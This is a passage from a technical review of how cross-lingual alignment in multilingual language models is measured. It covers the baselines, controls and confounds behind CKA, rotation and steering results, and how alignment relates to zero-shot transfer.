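The frame did not weaken the similarity of close relatives, as it should have if that similarity were mainly in the offsets. This part of the family signal is therefore probably mostly in the remainders, where centring would leave it. The signal that separates large families from one another may depend more on the offsets, which would fit Mathewson's explanation that the frame makes the language means more alike. Both suggestions rest on averages over all 135 languages. Repeating the test separately on centred vectors and on the language means would check them directly.

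### What a fair comparison needs

One requirement is to shuffle within families. A shuffle across all languages tests only whether the encoder reflects the families at all, and a few large, well-separated families are enough to pass that test.

Shared script is another possible explanation. Of the 321 subfamily pairs, 268 share a script, so words that sound alike tend to be spelled alike and to share tokens. But the correlation also holds among the 53 pairs with different scripts, such as Hindi and Urdu or Russian and Polish, where a shared script can't explain it. However, the p-values for these pairs come from a test that treats the pairs as independent.

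NLLB-200's language tag still has an influence when two languages use different scripts. Kudugunta and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the language vectors learned by translation models grouped by family. The tags for Hindi and Urdu may therefore be similar, and swapping in the tag of an unrelated language would show how much of the correlation comes from the tags.

Language pairs with the same script still differ in how many word pieces they share, so shared vocabulary needs its own baseline. Chelombitko, Hämäläinen and Komissarov (2026), in *Subword-Based Comparative Linguistics across 242 Languages Using Wikipedia Glottosets*, compared only the word pieces that tokenisers learn from each language's Wikipedia, with no neural network. The overlap correlated with language relatedness at 0.329 in a Mantel test. This isn't directly comparable with Mathewson's 0.24, since the languages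 and the measure of relatedness differ, but it shows that a tokeniser alone can produce a correlation of that size. A fair test would compute the overlap for the same 88 languages and measure what the encoder adds beyond it.

Contact between languages is harder to control for, because phonetic distance reflects it too. In *Global-scale phylogenetic linguistic inference from lexical resources* (2018), a phonetic distance based on the same database correlated at 0.252 with geographic distance. *Discovering Representation Sprachbund For Multilingual Pre-Training* (2021) found that similarity between language representations follows regions of contact as well as families. We therefore can't tell from agreement with phonetic distance whether the encoder has picked up common descent or borrowing.

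Mathewson's family test does not control for the amount of training data. In NLLB-200, the 40 languages with the most resources have an average cosine distance of 0.24 to the other languages, compared with 0.30 for the remaining 95. If most languages in one subfamily have plenty of data and those in another have little, the encoder's distances will differ between the subfamilies regardless of their history. Matching language pairs by amount of training data, or including it as a variable in the correlation, would separate its effect from that of family history.

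## Training runs as the baseline: no parallel data, no second language, another seed

Most of the baselines so far (other sentences, other words, an average vector) come from the same trained model as the score. They show whether a score is high for that model, but not why. Testing whether translated text or a second language caused the alignment requires training another model without it, as three studies from 2026 did.

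### Leaving out the parallel text

Developers often add translated sentence pairs to a model's training text because they expect the pairs to align the languages. Leino and Tiedemann tested this by training four generative models, each with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, on 200 billion tokens each, 80% English and 20% Finnish. Translated pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. In all four models, 5% of the text came from the same collection of translations, so that a difference in subject matter wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the pairing.

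They then compared 2,000 Finnish news sentences with their English translations at every layer, using mean pooling and cosine similarity. As a baseline, they averaged each Finnish sentence's similarity to 50 random English ones. The similarity of translations rose steeply between layers 4 and 6, stayed high, and dropped sharply after layer 22. The random pairs followed the same curve, so its shape mostly reflects anisotropy. Without that baseline, the two languages would seem to converge in the middle layers and separate again.

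The gap between translations and random pairs is more informative. All the trained models had one, but so did the untrained network mentioned earlier, so a gap alone doesn't show that the model learned anything. Leino and Tiedemann call the cosine results somewhat unreliable. Their conclusion that the languages share representations rests on other measures, mainly PWCCA on 20,000 translation pairs. It stayed near 0.7 through the middle layers, far above both the untrained network and shuffled pairs. (The score for shuffled pairs isn't zero. With 2,048 neurons and 20,000 sentences, the squared correlations of pure noise average about 0.10.)

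None of the measures rose steadily with the amount of parallel text. For one measure, Leino and Tiedemann counted how many of the 132,096 neurons had activations that separated one language from the other with an average precision of at least 0.9. For another, they added a "Finnish" direction to the vectors while the model continued an English story, and had a second model grade from 1 to 4 how well the Finnish continuation fitted. The last row gives the loss relative to continuing a Finnish translation of the story.

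| Share of parallel text | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons specific to Finnish | 496 | 423 | 398 | 437 |
| Neurons specific to English | 317 | 274 | 243 | 279 |
| Loss of coherence | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The models with the most and the least parallel text lost equally little coherence. Parallel text seemed to reduce the number of language-specific neurons, though the 5% model had more of them than the 2% model. Parallel text may also have sped up early alignment, since the 5% model lost the least coherence during the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps.

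This baseline supports the narrow claim that adding up to 5% of translated pairs doesn't noticeably raise the alignment of English and Finnish in a model of this size. It can't show that alignment needs no translations, because the 0% model lacks only the pairs that the researchers added deliberately, and web pages also contain translations, as Leino and Tiedemann acknowledge.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares models of 1.35 billion parameters trained with and without documents that mix two languages. The training data was web text that paired English with German, Spanish or French. About 2% of the documents mixed two languages, and about 14% of those were translations, or roughly 0.3% of all documents. Removing the mixed documents cut the translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU, which measures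 overlap with human translations on a scale of 100. Question answering across languages fell by 10% on average, and understanding and reasoning tasks changed by at most 4%. Putting back only the translations restored the translation score to 20.2.

Shao and colleagues found that the models trained without mixed documents lost much of the alignment between individual words but kept most of it between sentences. That fits Leino and Tiedemann's result, which comes mostly from sentence vectors. It also means that parallel text makes little difference to sentence alignment but does matter for translation.

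### Leaving out the second language

Zhou and colleagues went further and used models that had each been trained on one language. Most of their tests use Goldfish, a family of small generative models with the same architecture and separate vocabularies. They compared nine languages, which give 36 pairs, mainly using the 125-million-parameter models trained on 1,000 MB of text. In a sample of the non-English training text, at most 0.1% of lines were in English. They ran translated sentences through the two models in each pair and compared the models' internal representations with CKA. Translations scored higher than shuffled sentences for every pair at every layer.

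The shuffled baseline kept one language's sentences in order and rearranged the other's with a single random permutation, reused at all layers. This changes only how the sentences are paired, so the vectors, the numbers of sentences and neurons, the means, the variances and the anisotropy all stay the same. The gap between the original and shuffled pairings therefore can't come from the shared architecture or from general properties of the two sets of vectors.

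The gap need not come entirely from meaning. A sentence and its translation also tend to have similar lengths and the same names and numbers, and shuffling breaks those links too. Shuffling only among sentences of similar length and topic would show how much of the gap remains. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* makes the related point that when samples come in groups, the permutations need to respect those groups.

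Shuffled CKA isn't zero because ordinary CKA gives even pure noise a positive score when there are few sentences. The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two tables of dot products, where each sentence is multiplied by itself and the result is always positive. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) show that the noise score for two models of different widths is roughly the geometric mean of their separate noise scores. For 1,000 sentences and models with 2,048 and 1,536 neurons, this is 0.64. Zhou and colleagues compared two such models, one English and one Polish, and the shuffled score was only 0.13, because real vectors vary in far fewer directions than noise does. Shuffling the actual data therefore gives a better floor than the approximation.

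The floor also differs between datasets. These scores are from Tatoeba, a collection of translated sentences, and use mean pooling at the last layer. The final column shows the gap divided by 1 minus the shuffled score.

| Pair | Translations | Shuffled | Gap | Gap as a share of the possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Hindi–Russian | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
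| English–Chinese | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Hindi–Russian is the best aligned of the three pairs by raw score, the worst by the gap, and in the middle by the rescaled gap. Its high floor is probably due to the small number of Hindi–Russian sentences in Tatoeba. The raw ranking is surely wrong, but the gap and the rescaled gap also give different rankings, so a shuffled baseline alone isn't enough to rank pairs with different floors.

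Debiased CKA, which corrects for the diagonal, averages about zero on unrelated data and would avoid most of this problem. When Murphy and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with recordings of the brain's magnetic activity, ordinary CKA was the same whether or not they shuffled the recordings, while debiased CKA showed no alignment in either case. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), shuffling even raised ordinary CKA.

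Zhou and colleagues used the ordinary version, so their evidence is the gap between translated and shuffled sentences, which holds up well. For FLORES, a standard set of translated sentences, they report averages of 0.72 for translations and 0.15 for shuffled sentences in their summary, but the 36 pairs listed in their appendix average 0.79 and 0.23. They don't explain the difference, but the gap is nearly the same, 0.57 or 0.56. Five models of one billion parameters or more, from separate research groups, averaged 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

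### A rotation between two models

CKA doesn't change when one set of vectors rotates, so a high score leaves open how to get from one model's space to the other's. Zhou and colleagues looked for the rotation (or reflection) $W$ that brings one model's sentence vectors $X$ closest to the other's, $Y$:

$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W^{\top}W = I}\|XW - Y\|_F^2$$

Finding the rotation $W$ that best maps one language's vectors onto the other's is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. $W$ was fitted on about 4,000 translation pairs and tested on about 1,000 others. With the rotation, the nearest vector in the other language belonged to the right translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. More flexible maps moved the vectors closer to their targets but found the right translation less often (about 81% of the time), probably because they distorted the angles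 that cosine similarity depends on.

The 0.2% is a weak baseline because nothing makes two separately trained models use the same coordinates, so the unmapped search was bound to fail. The held-out sentences are the better control. A rotation in 768 dimensions has almost 300,000 free parameters and can fit chance patterns in its training pairs, but those patterns wouldn't help with new sentences.

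Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a model can use the rotated vectors. They ran a prompt about one country's capital through the German model and replaced its internal state for the country's name with the English model's rotated state for a different country. This raised the probability of the other country's capital in 85% of 870 cases. The German model's own state for the other country raised it in 98% of cases, and random vectors with the same mean and covariance raised it in about half. Zhou and colleagues describe the 85% as flipping the model's prediction, but the measure counts any rise in probability. They also chose the layer where the replacement begins separately for each language, based on the results. When the replacement always began at layer 2, the rotated state raised the probability in 79.7% of cases and random vectors in 48.5%.

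### What joint training adds

Wu and colleagues had found much the same in encoders years earlier, in work often cited as Conneau et al. (2020). They trained separate eight-layer BERT models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese, and fitted rotations between them that matched up single words, words in context and whole sentences. They also fed the rotated output of, say, the Chinese model into layers trained for an English task. This worked fairly well for parsing and for finding names, though usually less well than a model trained on both languages.

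The Goldfish study lacks that bilingual model as a baseline. Wu and colleagues computed CKA for pairs of monolingual models, for bilingual models and for encoders with random weights. The bilingual models scored only slightly higher than the monolingual pairs, and the difference was smaller for more distant languages. Most of the similarity that CKA measures in a joint model thus seems to arise without joint training, because people use language to describe the same world and the models are trained in similar ways.

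But CKA can't detect the main thing that joint training provides, a common set of coordinates, as the quarter turn in the toy example showed. Without a rotation, retrieval found 0.2% of translations with monolingual Goldfish models and 77.6% with mBERT. The models, languages and candidate pools differ, but those differences couldn't plausibly explain a gap that large. Zero-shot transfer also depends on common coordinates.

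Wu and colleagues also trained bilingual models that shared less and less between the two languages, then tested zero-shot transfer on natural language inference. Removing all shared vocabulary lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. Giving each language its own embeddings and its own copy of the lowest six of the eight layers lowered it by 29.6 points, to 40.6%, compared with 33% for guessing. This suggests that the common coordinates come from passing both languages through enough of the same layers, and that the languages don't need words in common.

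### The same language with another seed

Training two languages together may also change how a model represents one of them. To measure this in *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee and colleagues trained 40 generative models of 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

They wrote 50 contrasts, such as red versus white, and in each model took the direction from one end of each contrast to the other. A concept's position on a contrast is the dot product of its vector with that direction. The disagreement between two models is the average absolute difference in position over 1,000 English concepts. They took each disagreement between a bilingual and an English-only model and subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in random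 seed. The table shows the median of this excess across the eight languages.

| What the two models have in common | Disagreement between seeds | Excess with a second language | Excess as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English, same documents | 2.26 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English, different documents | 2.26 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training, same documents | 3.20 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training, different documents | 3.20 | 0.32 | 10% |

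The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons, so a second language seems to shift English concepts. But the shift is small compared with the difference between seeds. The paper's main table and figures show only the excess. The disagreement between seeds also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.18 in the first two settings and 0.30 in the last two. In the first two settings, the typical bilingual model is therefore no further from an English-only model than an unusual English-only run would be.

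The evidence is the consistency across languages, and even that may be weaker than it looks. Each bilingual condition has one seed, and all eight languages in a setting appear to have been compared with the same English-only model. If that model was atypical, all eight values would rise together.

No setting can match the bilingual and English-only models on both the amount of English and the total training. With equal English, the bilingual model trains for twice as long. With equal total training, it sees half as much English, which may explain part of the larger excess in that setting. In the settings with different documents, if the English-only seeds all read the same documents, the disagreement between them doesn't include the effect of reading different English text, so some of that effect ends up in the excess.

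Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise that the differences survive alignment. They fitted a rotation between each pair of models on 3,000 common English words and then measured the 1,000 concepts, which were not among those words. Fitting it on the input vectors left an average error of 0.041 per word, and fitting it on the vectors from inside the network left 0.194. The excess inside the network was 0.386 both times. That is no coincidence, because rotating a model's concept vector $x$ and its contrast direction $u$ together can't change their dot product:

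$$\langle xW, uW\rangle = xWW^{\top}u^{\top} = \langle x, u\rangle$$

The measure doesn't depend on the rotation, so getting the same result after rotating adds no evidence. An unrestricted linear map could have changed the result, and using one raised the excess to 0.580. Such a map can stretch the space, so that figure isn't on the same scale as the seed baseline above.

For a similar reason, the comparison between layers is weak evidence that the second language acts mainly on the later processing. The excess was 0.386 inside the network and 0.014 in the input vectors, but the disagreement between seeds is also about twenty times as large inside the network. As a share of that disagreement, the excess is about 14% inside the network and 11% at the input.

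Mukherjee and colleagues chose most of their concepts for their cultural associations, such as food, religion and family. For comparison, they ran the same test on 100 ordinary physical words, including body parts. The excess for those words was 0.483, higher than for the cultural concepts. The second language therefore seems to change the model's English in general, and the result gives no reason to think that it brings in its speakers' culture.

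In the parallel-data study, Leino and Tiedemann trained one model for each amount of parallel text, so they couldn't measure how much their neuron counts vary between seeds. The drop from 496 Finnish-specific neurons to between 398 and 437 may be an effect of the translations, or it may be variation between seeds.

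## Does a higher alignment score predict better transfer?

Researchers want aligned representations mostly because they expect them to improve zero-shot transfer, and they often justify an alignment score by showing that it correlates with transfer. Muller and colleagues did this for mBERT. They fine-tuned it on a task in one language, tested it on others, and compared each language's loss of accuracy with its CKA to the fine-tuning language, averaged over all layers. Languages with higher CKA lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.76 for parsing, 0.75 for part-of-speech tagging and 0.47 for named-entity recognition. CKA measured before fine-tuning predicted the loss about as well (0.79, 0.82 and 0.43).

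Each of these correlations is based on 17 languages. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.76 is roughly 0.4 to 0.9, and the correlation of 0.47 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.06, although Muller and colleagues call all three significant.

When they replaced the weights in mBERT's lower layers with random ones, both the CKA between languages and the transfer fell. But fine-tuning on English let these layers relearn English and gave them no text in any other language, so transfer would probably have collapsed even if alignment itself played no part.

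Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, tested four encoders on transfer from English to Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. They measured alignment by searching for a word's translation among words in context. The correlation between alignment and transfer ranged from 0.51 to 0.95, depending partly on the pool they searched. For the last layer before fine-tuning, it was 0.51 to 0.69 when the pool held only words of the other language, and 0.82 to 0.86 when it also held words of the query's own language. A language offset hardly affects the one-language search but can make the mixed one fail, as in the toy example with offsets 3 and −3. The offset also separates Arabic vectors from the English vectors a classifier was trained on, so it makes sense that the mixed search predicts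 transfer better.

Gaschi and colleagues computed each correlation from 100 data points, which came from four models, five languages and five random seeds. The seed only set the new classification layer and the order of the fine-tuning data, so there should be just 20 different alignment values before fine-tuning. When they held the model and language fixed and varied only the seed, the relationship between alignment and transfer no longer held, though the differences were small.

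### Support from generative models

Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, studied in-context learning, in which a model sees solved examples in its prompt and its weights don't change. They gave six models four examples in one language and a question in another, on seven tasks in up to 18 languages. Last-layer CKA between the two languages correlated with accuracy much more strongly than grammatical, phonological or family similarity did. The strength of the correlation varied by task and model.

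The accuracy here is the raw score in the language of the question, and languages differ a lot in how well the models handle them. A pattern that Philippy and colleagues report suggests that these differences dominate. They gave each language a recipient score (its average accuracy when the examples came from other languages) and a donor score (the average accuracy of the other languages when the examples came from it). The two correlated at −0.93, which they interpret as strong recipients being weak donors. But suppose the language of the examples made no difference, and accuracy in each of $n$ languages were simply $r_\ell$. Then

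$$\text{recipient}(\ell) = r_\ell, \qquad \text{donor}(\ell) = \frac{\sum_k r_k - r_\ell}{n-1}$$

If only the question's language mattered, the correlation would be exactly −1, because the donor average for English leaves out English, the easiest language. The observed −0.93 is close to that.

CKA may predict transfer better than linguistic similarity does because it may be higher for languages that the model knows well, while grammar and family carry little information about how well the model knows a language. To test whether alignment helps transfer, a study would fix the language of the question and check whether better-aligned example languages give higher accuracy.

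*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) controlled for more variables. It fitted a statistical model to the scores of seven open AI models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages, with terms for the benchmark, the language, the AI model and their combinations. The statistical model also included script, language family and six numerical predictors, on a common scale so that their effects could be compared: CKA to English at the middle layer, tokens per word, the resources available in the language (on a five-step scale), and three measures of linguistic distance from English.

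CKA to English was the only one of the six with a clearly positive association in every group of tasks. An increase of one standard deviation went with 6.5 more points of accuracy on understanding tasks (90% interval 5.1 to 7.9) and 9.4 more on reasoning (7.4 to 11.6). Uppadhyay and colleagues recommend CKA as a way to rank models by their multilingual potential that takes little compute, but they call the result correlational. The outcome is accuracy in each language rather than zero-shot transfer, since the models had trained on text in many of these languages.

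The relationship is less steady in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), where the correlation between cosine similarity and task accuracy varied with the dataset, layer and model. For LaBSE on a commonsense reasoning test, the correlation was weak and not significant.

### The shared-cause problem

Languages that have plenty of training text or are related to English tend to align well with English and score well on tasks. Alignment can therefore correlate with task scores across languages even if it does nothing for transfer.

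Let $A$ be alignment, $T$ transfer and $R$ a common cause, such as the amount of training text. If $A$ and $T$ both depend on $R$ and are otherwise unrelated, then

$$\rho_{AT} = \rho_{AR}\,\rho_{TR}$$

If each correlates with $R$ at 0.87, they correlate with each other at 0.76, the value that Muller and colleagues found for parsing. An analyst who measured $R$ exactly could remove its influence with the partial correlation,

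$$\rho_{AT\cdot R} = \frac{\rho_{AT} - \rho_{AR}\,\rho_{TR}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AR}^2)(1-\rho_{TR}^2)}}$$

which is 0 in this example. But suppose that the analyst only has a rough measure that correlates with the true $R$ at 0.8 and has unrelated errors. Both correlations with the measure are then 0.70, and the partial correlation comes out at 0.53, although alignment still has no effect.

This matters for *DEPART* because its control for resources has only five steps and is the same for every AI model, so it misses differences in how much Hindi, for example, each model was trained on. More Hindi training data can raise both a model's CKA between Hindi and English and its Hindi scores, and most developers don't publish the amount. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute the remaining differences between model-language pairs to undisclosed training data. Before they added CKA to their statistical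 model, the possible common causes (resource level, linguistic distance, script and family) already accounted for 79% of the variation between languages on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues' results for separately trained models show that model quality alone can raise alignment. Across 36 language pairs, CKA was higher when the two models predicted text in their own languages better (its correlation with their average loss was −0.43). Since the models shared no training, the higher alignment can't have come from one language helping the other.

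Counting pairs of languages also makes a study look larger than it is. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using the 1.7-billion-parameter XGLM and 17 languages. For each language, Rahbar trained a linear probe at the model's middle layer to tell sentences with correct subject-verb agreement from sentences with an error. Rahbar then took two measurements for each of the 272 ordered pairs. The first applied language A's probe to language B. The second added A's probe direction to the model's vectors while it processed sentences in B, and recorded how much the model's preference for the correct sentence grew.

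Steering strengthened the preference in B by 2.85 nats (units of log-probability) more on average than random directions of the same size did. This advantage seemed to shrink as the grammatical distance between A and B grew (r = −0.22), and shuffling the 272 pairs gave p = 0.0006 for the trend. But each language appears in 32 pairs, so Rahbar also shuffled the 17 language names, as the Mantel test does, and the trend was no longer significant (p = 0.155).

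For probe transfer, the correlation with distance survived that test (r = −0.66, p = 0.0001) but had a different weakness. Four probes (Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic) did no better than guessing on their own language, so they had nothing to transfer, and those languages were among the five most distant from the rest. Without these four, the correlation was −0.47, with a bootstrap interval from −0.77 to +0.18. Removing them also narrowed the range of distances, which weakens any correlation, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the faulty probes.

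Rahbar tested linguistic distance, not an alignment score, and only for one grammatical phenomenon at one layer of one model. But the counting problem applies to any correlation over language pairs, including the −0.43 that Zhou and colleagues report.

### Comparing questions within one language

*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared individual questions within each language. It took the questions that a model answered correctly in English and split them by whether the model also answered the translation correctly. A question counted as aligned if each answer option, read together with the question's text, was closer to its own translation than to the translation of a wrong option. Across three models of 8 billion parameters, 24 languages and three benchmarks, questions that the model got right in both languages were more often aligned than those it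 got right only in English.

The amount of training text can't produce this difference, because it is the same for every question in a language. Translation quality might, since a clumsy translation could lower both alignment and accuracy.

Ravisankar and colleagues therefore also ran Llama 3.1 8B on questions that it got wrong in a language such as French, and replaced its vector at one layer with the vector from the English version of the question. At some middle layers, this corrected more answers than using a vector from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. This control matters because the English vector may already encode the correct letter, which would correct the French answer without transferring any of the question's meaning.

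The experiment shows that the English vector contains something the French run lacks. That could be a better understanding of the question, or it could be the content of the answer, which an unrelated question with the same answer letter wouldn't supply. The experiment also replaces the whole vector, so it can't show that moving the French vector partway towards the English one would help.

### Training a model to align better

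If alignment causes transfer, training a model for alignment should improve transfer. *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?* (Wu and Dredze, 2020) tested this with several training objectives on four tasks, repeating each run with different seeds. Overall, the objectives didn't improve performance, and switching to a better base model helped more. The thesis *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) reports that, for XLM-R, two older methods did worse than no alignment training on three of four tasks, and methods that also push unrelated words apart made no difference.

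Gaschi and colleagues aligned a small model, distilmBERT, using word pairs from a bilingual dictionary. The alignment raised its accuracy on Arabic part-of-speech tagging after fine-tuning on English by 15.8 points, putting it 1.7 points ahead of the much larger XLM-R Large. They found the clearest gains in small models and distant languages, where there is presumably more room to improve alignment.

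In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained XLM-R base on about 100,000 sentence pairs from each of four language pairs: German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh and Korean–Kazakh. For each language pair, they trained seven models, each with a different combination of three loss terms, giving 28 models in total. The sentence term pulls translated sentences together and pushes other sentences apart. The token term pulls a vector towards the words that occur in a sentence or its translation, and away from other words. The masked-word term is XLM-R's original task of predicting hidden words.

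Veitsman and colleagues then trained each model on English data for part-of-speech tagging and for sorting sentences by topic, and tested it on nine other languages. In one version they trained the whole model, and in the other they trained only a linear layer on top of the frozen encoder. The table shows the change from ordinary XLM-R. Retrieval is the share of Kazakh–English searches that found the translation among the five nearest sentences, and cosine is the similarity of Kazakh and English translations, both averaged over the four models. The task columns give the lowest and highest change among the four, in points of accuracy.

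| Parts of the loss | Retrieval | Cosine | Tagging, whole model | Tagging, frozen | Topics, whole model | Topics, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XLM-R (accuracy) | | | 72 | 63 | 88 | 72 |
| Masked words | +4 | 0.00 | −2 to +2 | +6 to +10 | 0 to +1 | −4 to +2 |
| Tokens | −67 | −0.03 | −3 to +1 | −9 to +1 | −4 to −2 | −20 to −6 |
| Tokens, masked words | −3 | 0.00 | −2 to +2 | +6 to +8 | 0 | −6 to +1 |
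| Sentences | +6 | +0.01 | +1 to +2 | +1 to +4 | −1 to 0 | +10 to +15 |
| Sentences, masked words | +5 | +0.01 | 0 to +3 | +1 to +7 | 0 to +1 | +11 to +15 |
| Sentences, tokens | +3 | +0.01 | 0 to +1 | −2 to +3 | −1 to 0 | +10 to +14 |
| All three | +4 | +0.01 | 0 to +4 | −4 to −1 | −1 to +1 | +10 to +13 |

In two rows, the same gain in retrieval went with different transfer results, which is evidence against using retrieval to predict transfer. Training on masked words alone and training on all three parts each raised Kazakh–English retrieval by 4 points. With a frozen encoder, masked words alone improved tagging by 6 to 10 points and did little for topics, while all three parts made tagging slightly worse and improved topics by 10 to 13 points.

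Veitsman and colleagues present the token loss alone as a case where training for alignment hurt task performance. But it also destroyed retrieval, so the result supports the weaker claim that badly damaged alignment goes with worse transfer.

Alignment training made almost no difference when the whole model was trained. On topic classification, the best frozen encoder reached about 87%, just below the 88% that ordinary XLM-R reached with full training. Alignment training seems to provide something that full fine-tuning on English already achieves.

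Veitsman and colleagues explain the results by comparing gradients, the directions in which each objective would change the model's weights. The cosine between the gradients of the alignment loss and the task loss was mostly within 0.1 of zero for tagging and ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 for topic classification. They conclude that the alignment and task objectives are close to orthogonal, and that tagging is less compatible with alignment than topic classification is.

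The cosines need a baseline too. Two random directions among XLM-R's 270 million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00005, so gradients with a cosine of 0.12 are far from unrelated. The better comparison is the cosine between gradients from two batches of the same task, which may also be well below 1. Gradient conflict also explains the results only in part. The largest differences between objectives appeared with a frozen encoder, which receives no gradient from the task, so a conflict can't affect it at that stage. With full training, topics gained less than tagging, although their gradients agreed better with alignment. Topics may have had little room to improve at 88%.

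Studies that train for alignment also need to check how much of the increase in score depends on the content they aligned. Rahbar did this outside multilingual research, training small English models to match recordings of brain activity for the same sentences. In the smallest model, CKA with the recordings rose from 0.10 to 0.34. When Rahbar shuffled the recordings across sentences before training, CKA still rose to 0.31. Accuracy on a grammar test didn't improve significantly in either case. Multilingual studies could run the same check by training on shuffled translation pairs and reporting how far the alignment score rises.

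### A cleaner test with artificial languages

Artificial languages remove the differences in relatedness and resources that confound the correlations. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 2 million parameters from scratch on invented facts about when and where people were born and died. Sets of sentence templates served as two languages that shared only names, cities and years. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. They tested whether a model could recall a fact in a language in which it had never seen that fact.

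Every model recalled more than 99% of facts in the language it had learned them in. Across languages, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. To measure how far a model kept the languages apart, Blum and colleagues defined a unification score,

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the representations of one fact in the two languages and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the average cosine. The denominator is a built-in baseline, the similarity of a fact's different wordings within one language. (Their text describes it instead as the similarity of different facts in one language.) The score correlated with accuracy across languages at 0.97. Facts transferred fully only in models with unified representations, and the models that failed had gone through an early phase in which vectors grouped by language more than by meaning.

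The 0.97 correlation also has a shared cause, since models with more facts in both languages had higher scores and better transfer. But here the researchers could hold that number fixed. In one experiment, they added the same number of new facts in two ways, either evening out how often each answer appeared in the two languages or making the imbalance worse. In another, they used single characters as tokens and wrote both languages in lower case, or one in lower and one in upper case. Accuracy across languages was worse, and the representations separated more, when the imbalance made the language more useful for predicting the answer and when the different cases made the language easier to recognise.

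This is better evidence than a correlation over real languages, because nothing differs between the models except what the researchers changed. It still isn't a direct test of alignment, because Blum and colleagues changed the data rather than the vectors, and the data could have affected transfer in some other way. The models are also tiny, and the task is to look up one of four kinds of fact in a single step.

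A result from another artificial setting seems to contradict theirs. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained models on moves from the board game Othello, with a separate set of tokens for each "language". To measure alignment, they trained a probe to reconstruct the board from one language and tested it on another. The probe got about half of the squares right when the languages shared no tokens, and 97% when they shared four. But fine-tuning models with such well-aligned representations on one language didn't improve their performance in the other. It did improve performance in the other language when the models predicted the next move in a single set of output tokens, whichever language the input was in.

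The two studies differ in what the model has to produce. In Blum and colleagues' data, the answer "Bern" is the same token in both languages, so the languages shared outputs from the start. In Hua and colleagues' ordinary models, each language had its own output tokens, and learning to choose better among one language's tokens needn't help with the other's. This difference may explain the results, but neither study tested it across both settings, and one measured the recall of facts while the other measured fine-tuning. If the explanation is right, alignment should matter most for tasks such as natural language inference, where the labels are the same in every language, and should less often be enough for writing text in a new language.

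## Language directions in generative models: different from what?

Researchers who study models that generate text often speak of a "French direction", a vector that makes the model answer in French when they add it to its representations. The name for this intervention is steering. The usual way to find the direction is the difference of means. Let $m_t$ be the average representation, at one layer, of text in the target language, and $m_r$ the average for some reference text. Then

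$$d = m_t - m_r, \qquad h \mapsto h + \alpha\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

where $h$ is a token's representation and the steering strength $\alpha$ sets how far it moves. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of text have in common, so the reference decides what counts as French.

Studies subtract different references to get a language direction. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* always subtracts English, using questions and answers that exist in both English and the target language. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) subtracts the average of all the other languages, and *ReCoVeR the Target Language* subtracts the average of all languages, including the target.

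### One language, three directions

Suppose the average representation is (0, 0) for English, (4, 1) for French and (4, −1) for Spanish. The first coordinate separates the Romance languages from English, and the second separates French from Spanish.

| Reference | French direction | Spanish direction | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (4, 1) | (4, −1) | 0.88 |
| Average of the other two | (2, 1.5) | (2, −1.5) | 0.28 |
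| Each other | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | −1 |

The French direction is mostly a Romance direction when English is the reference, but it has no Romance component when Spanish is. The choice of reference also matters for steering. Adding the whole French-minus-English difference to the average English vector gives exactly the average French vector. Adding it to the average Spanish vector gives (8, 0), which is 4.1 away from French, although the average Spanish vector was only 2 away.

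Including the target in the average changes only the length of the direction. For $L$ languages,

$$m_t - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell} m_\ell = \frac{L-1}{L}\Big(m_t - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell \neq t} m_\ell\Big)$$

The references in *Multilingual Steering by Design* and *ReCoVeR the Target Language* are therefore equivalent if every language has the same weight. Both still depend on which languages are sampled. Adding Italian and Portuguese to the example would pull the average towards the Romance languages and remove more of what they share from the French direction.

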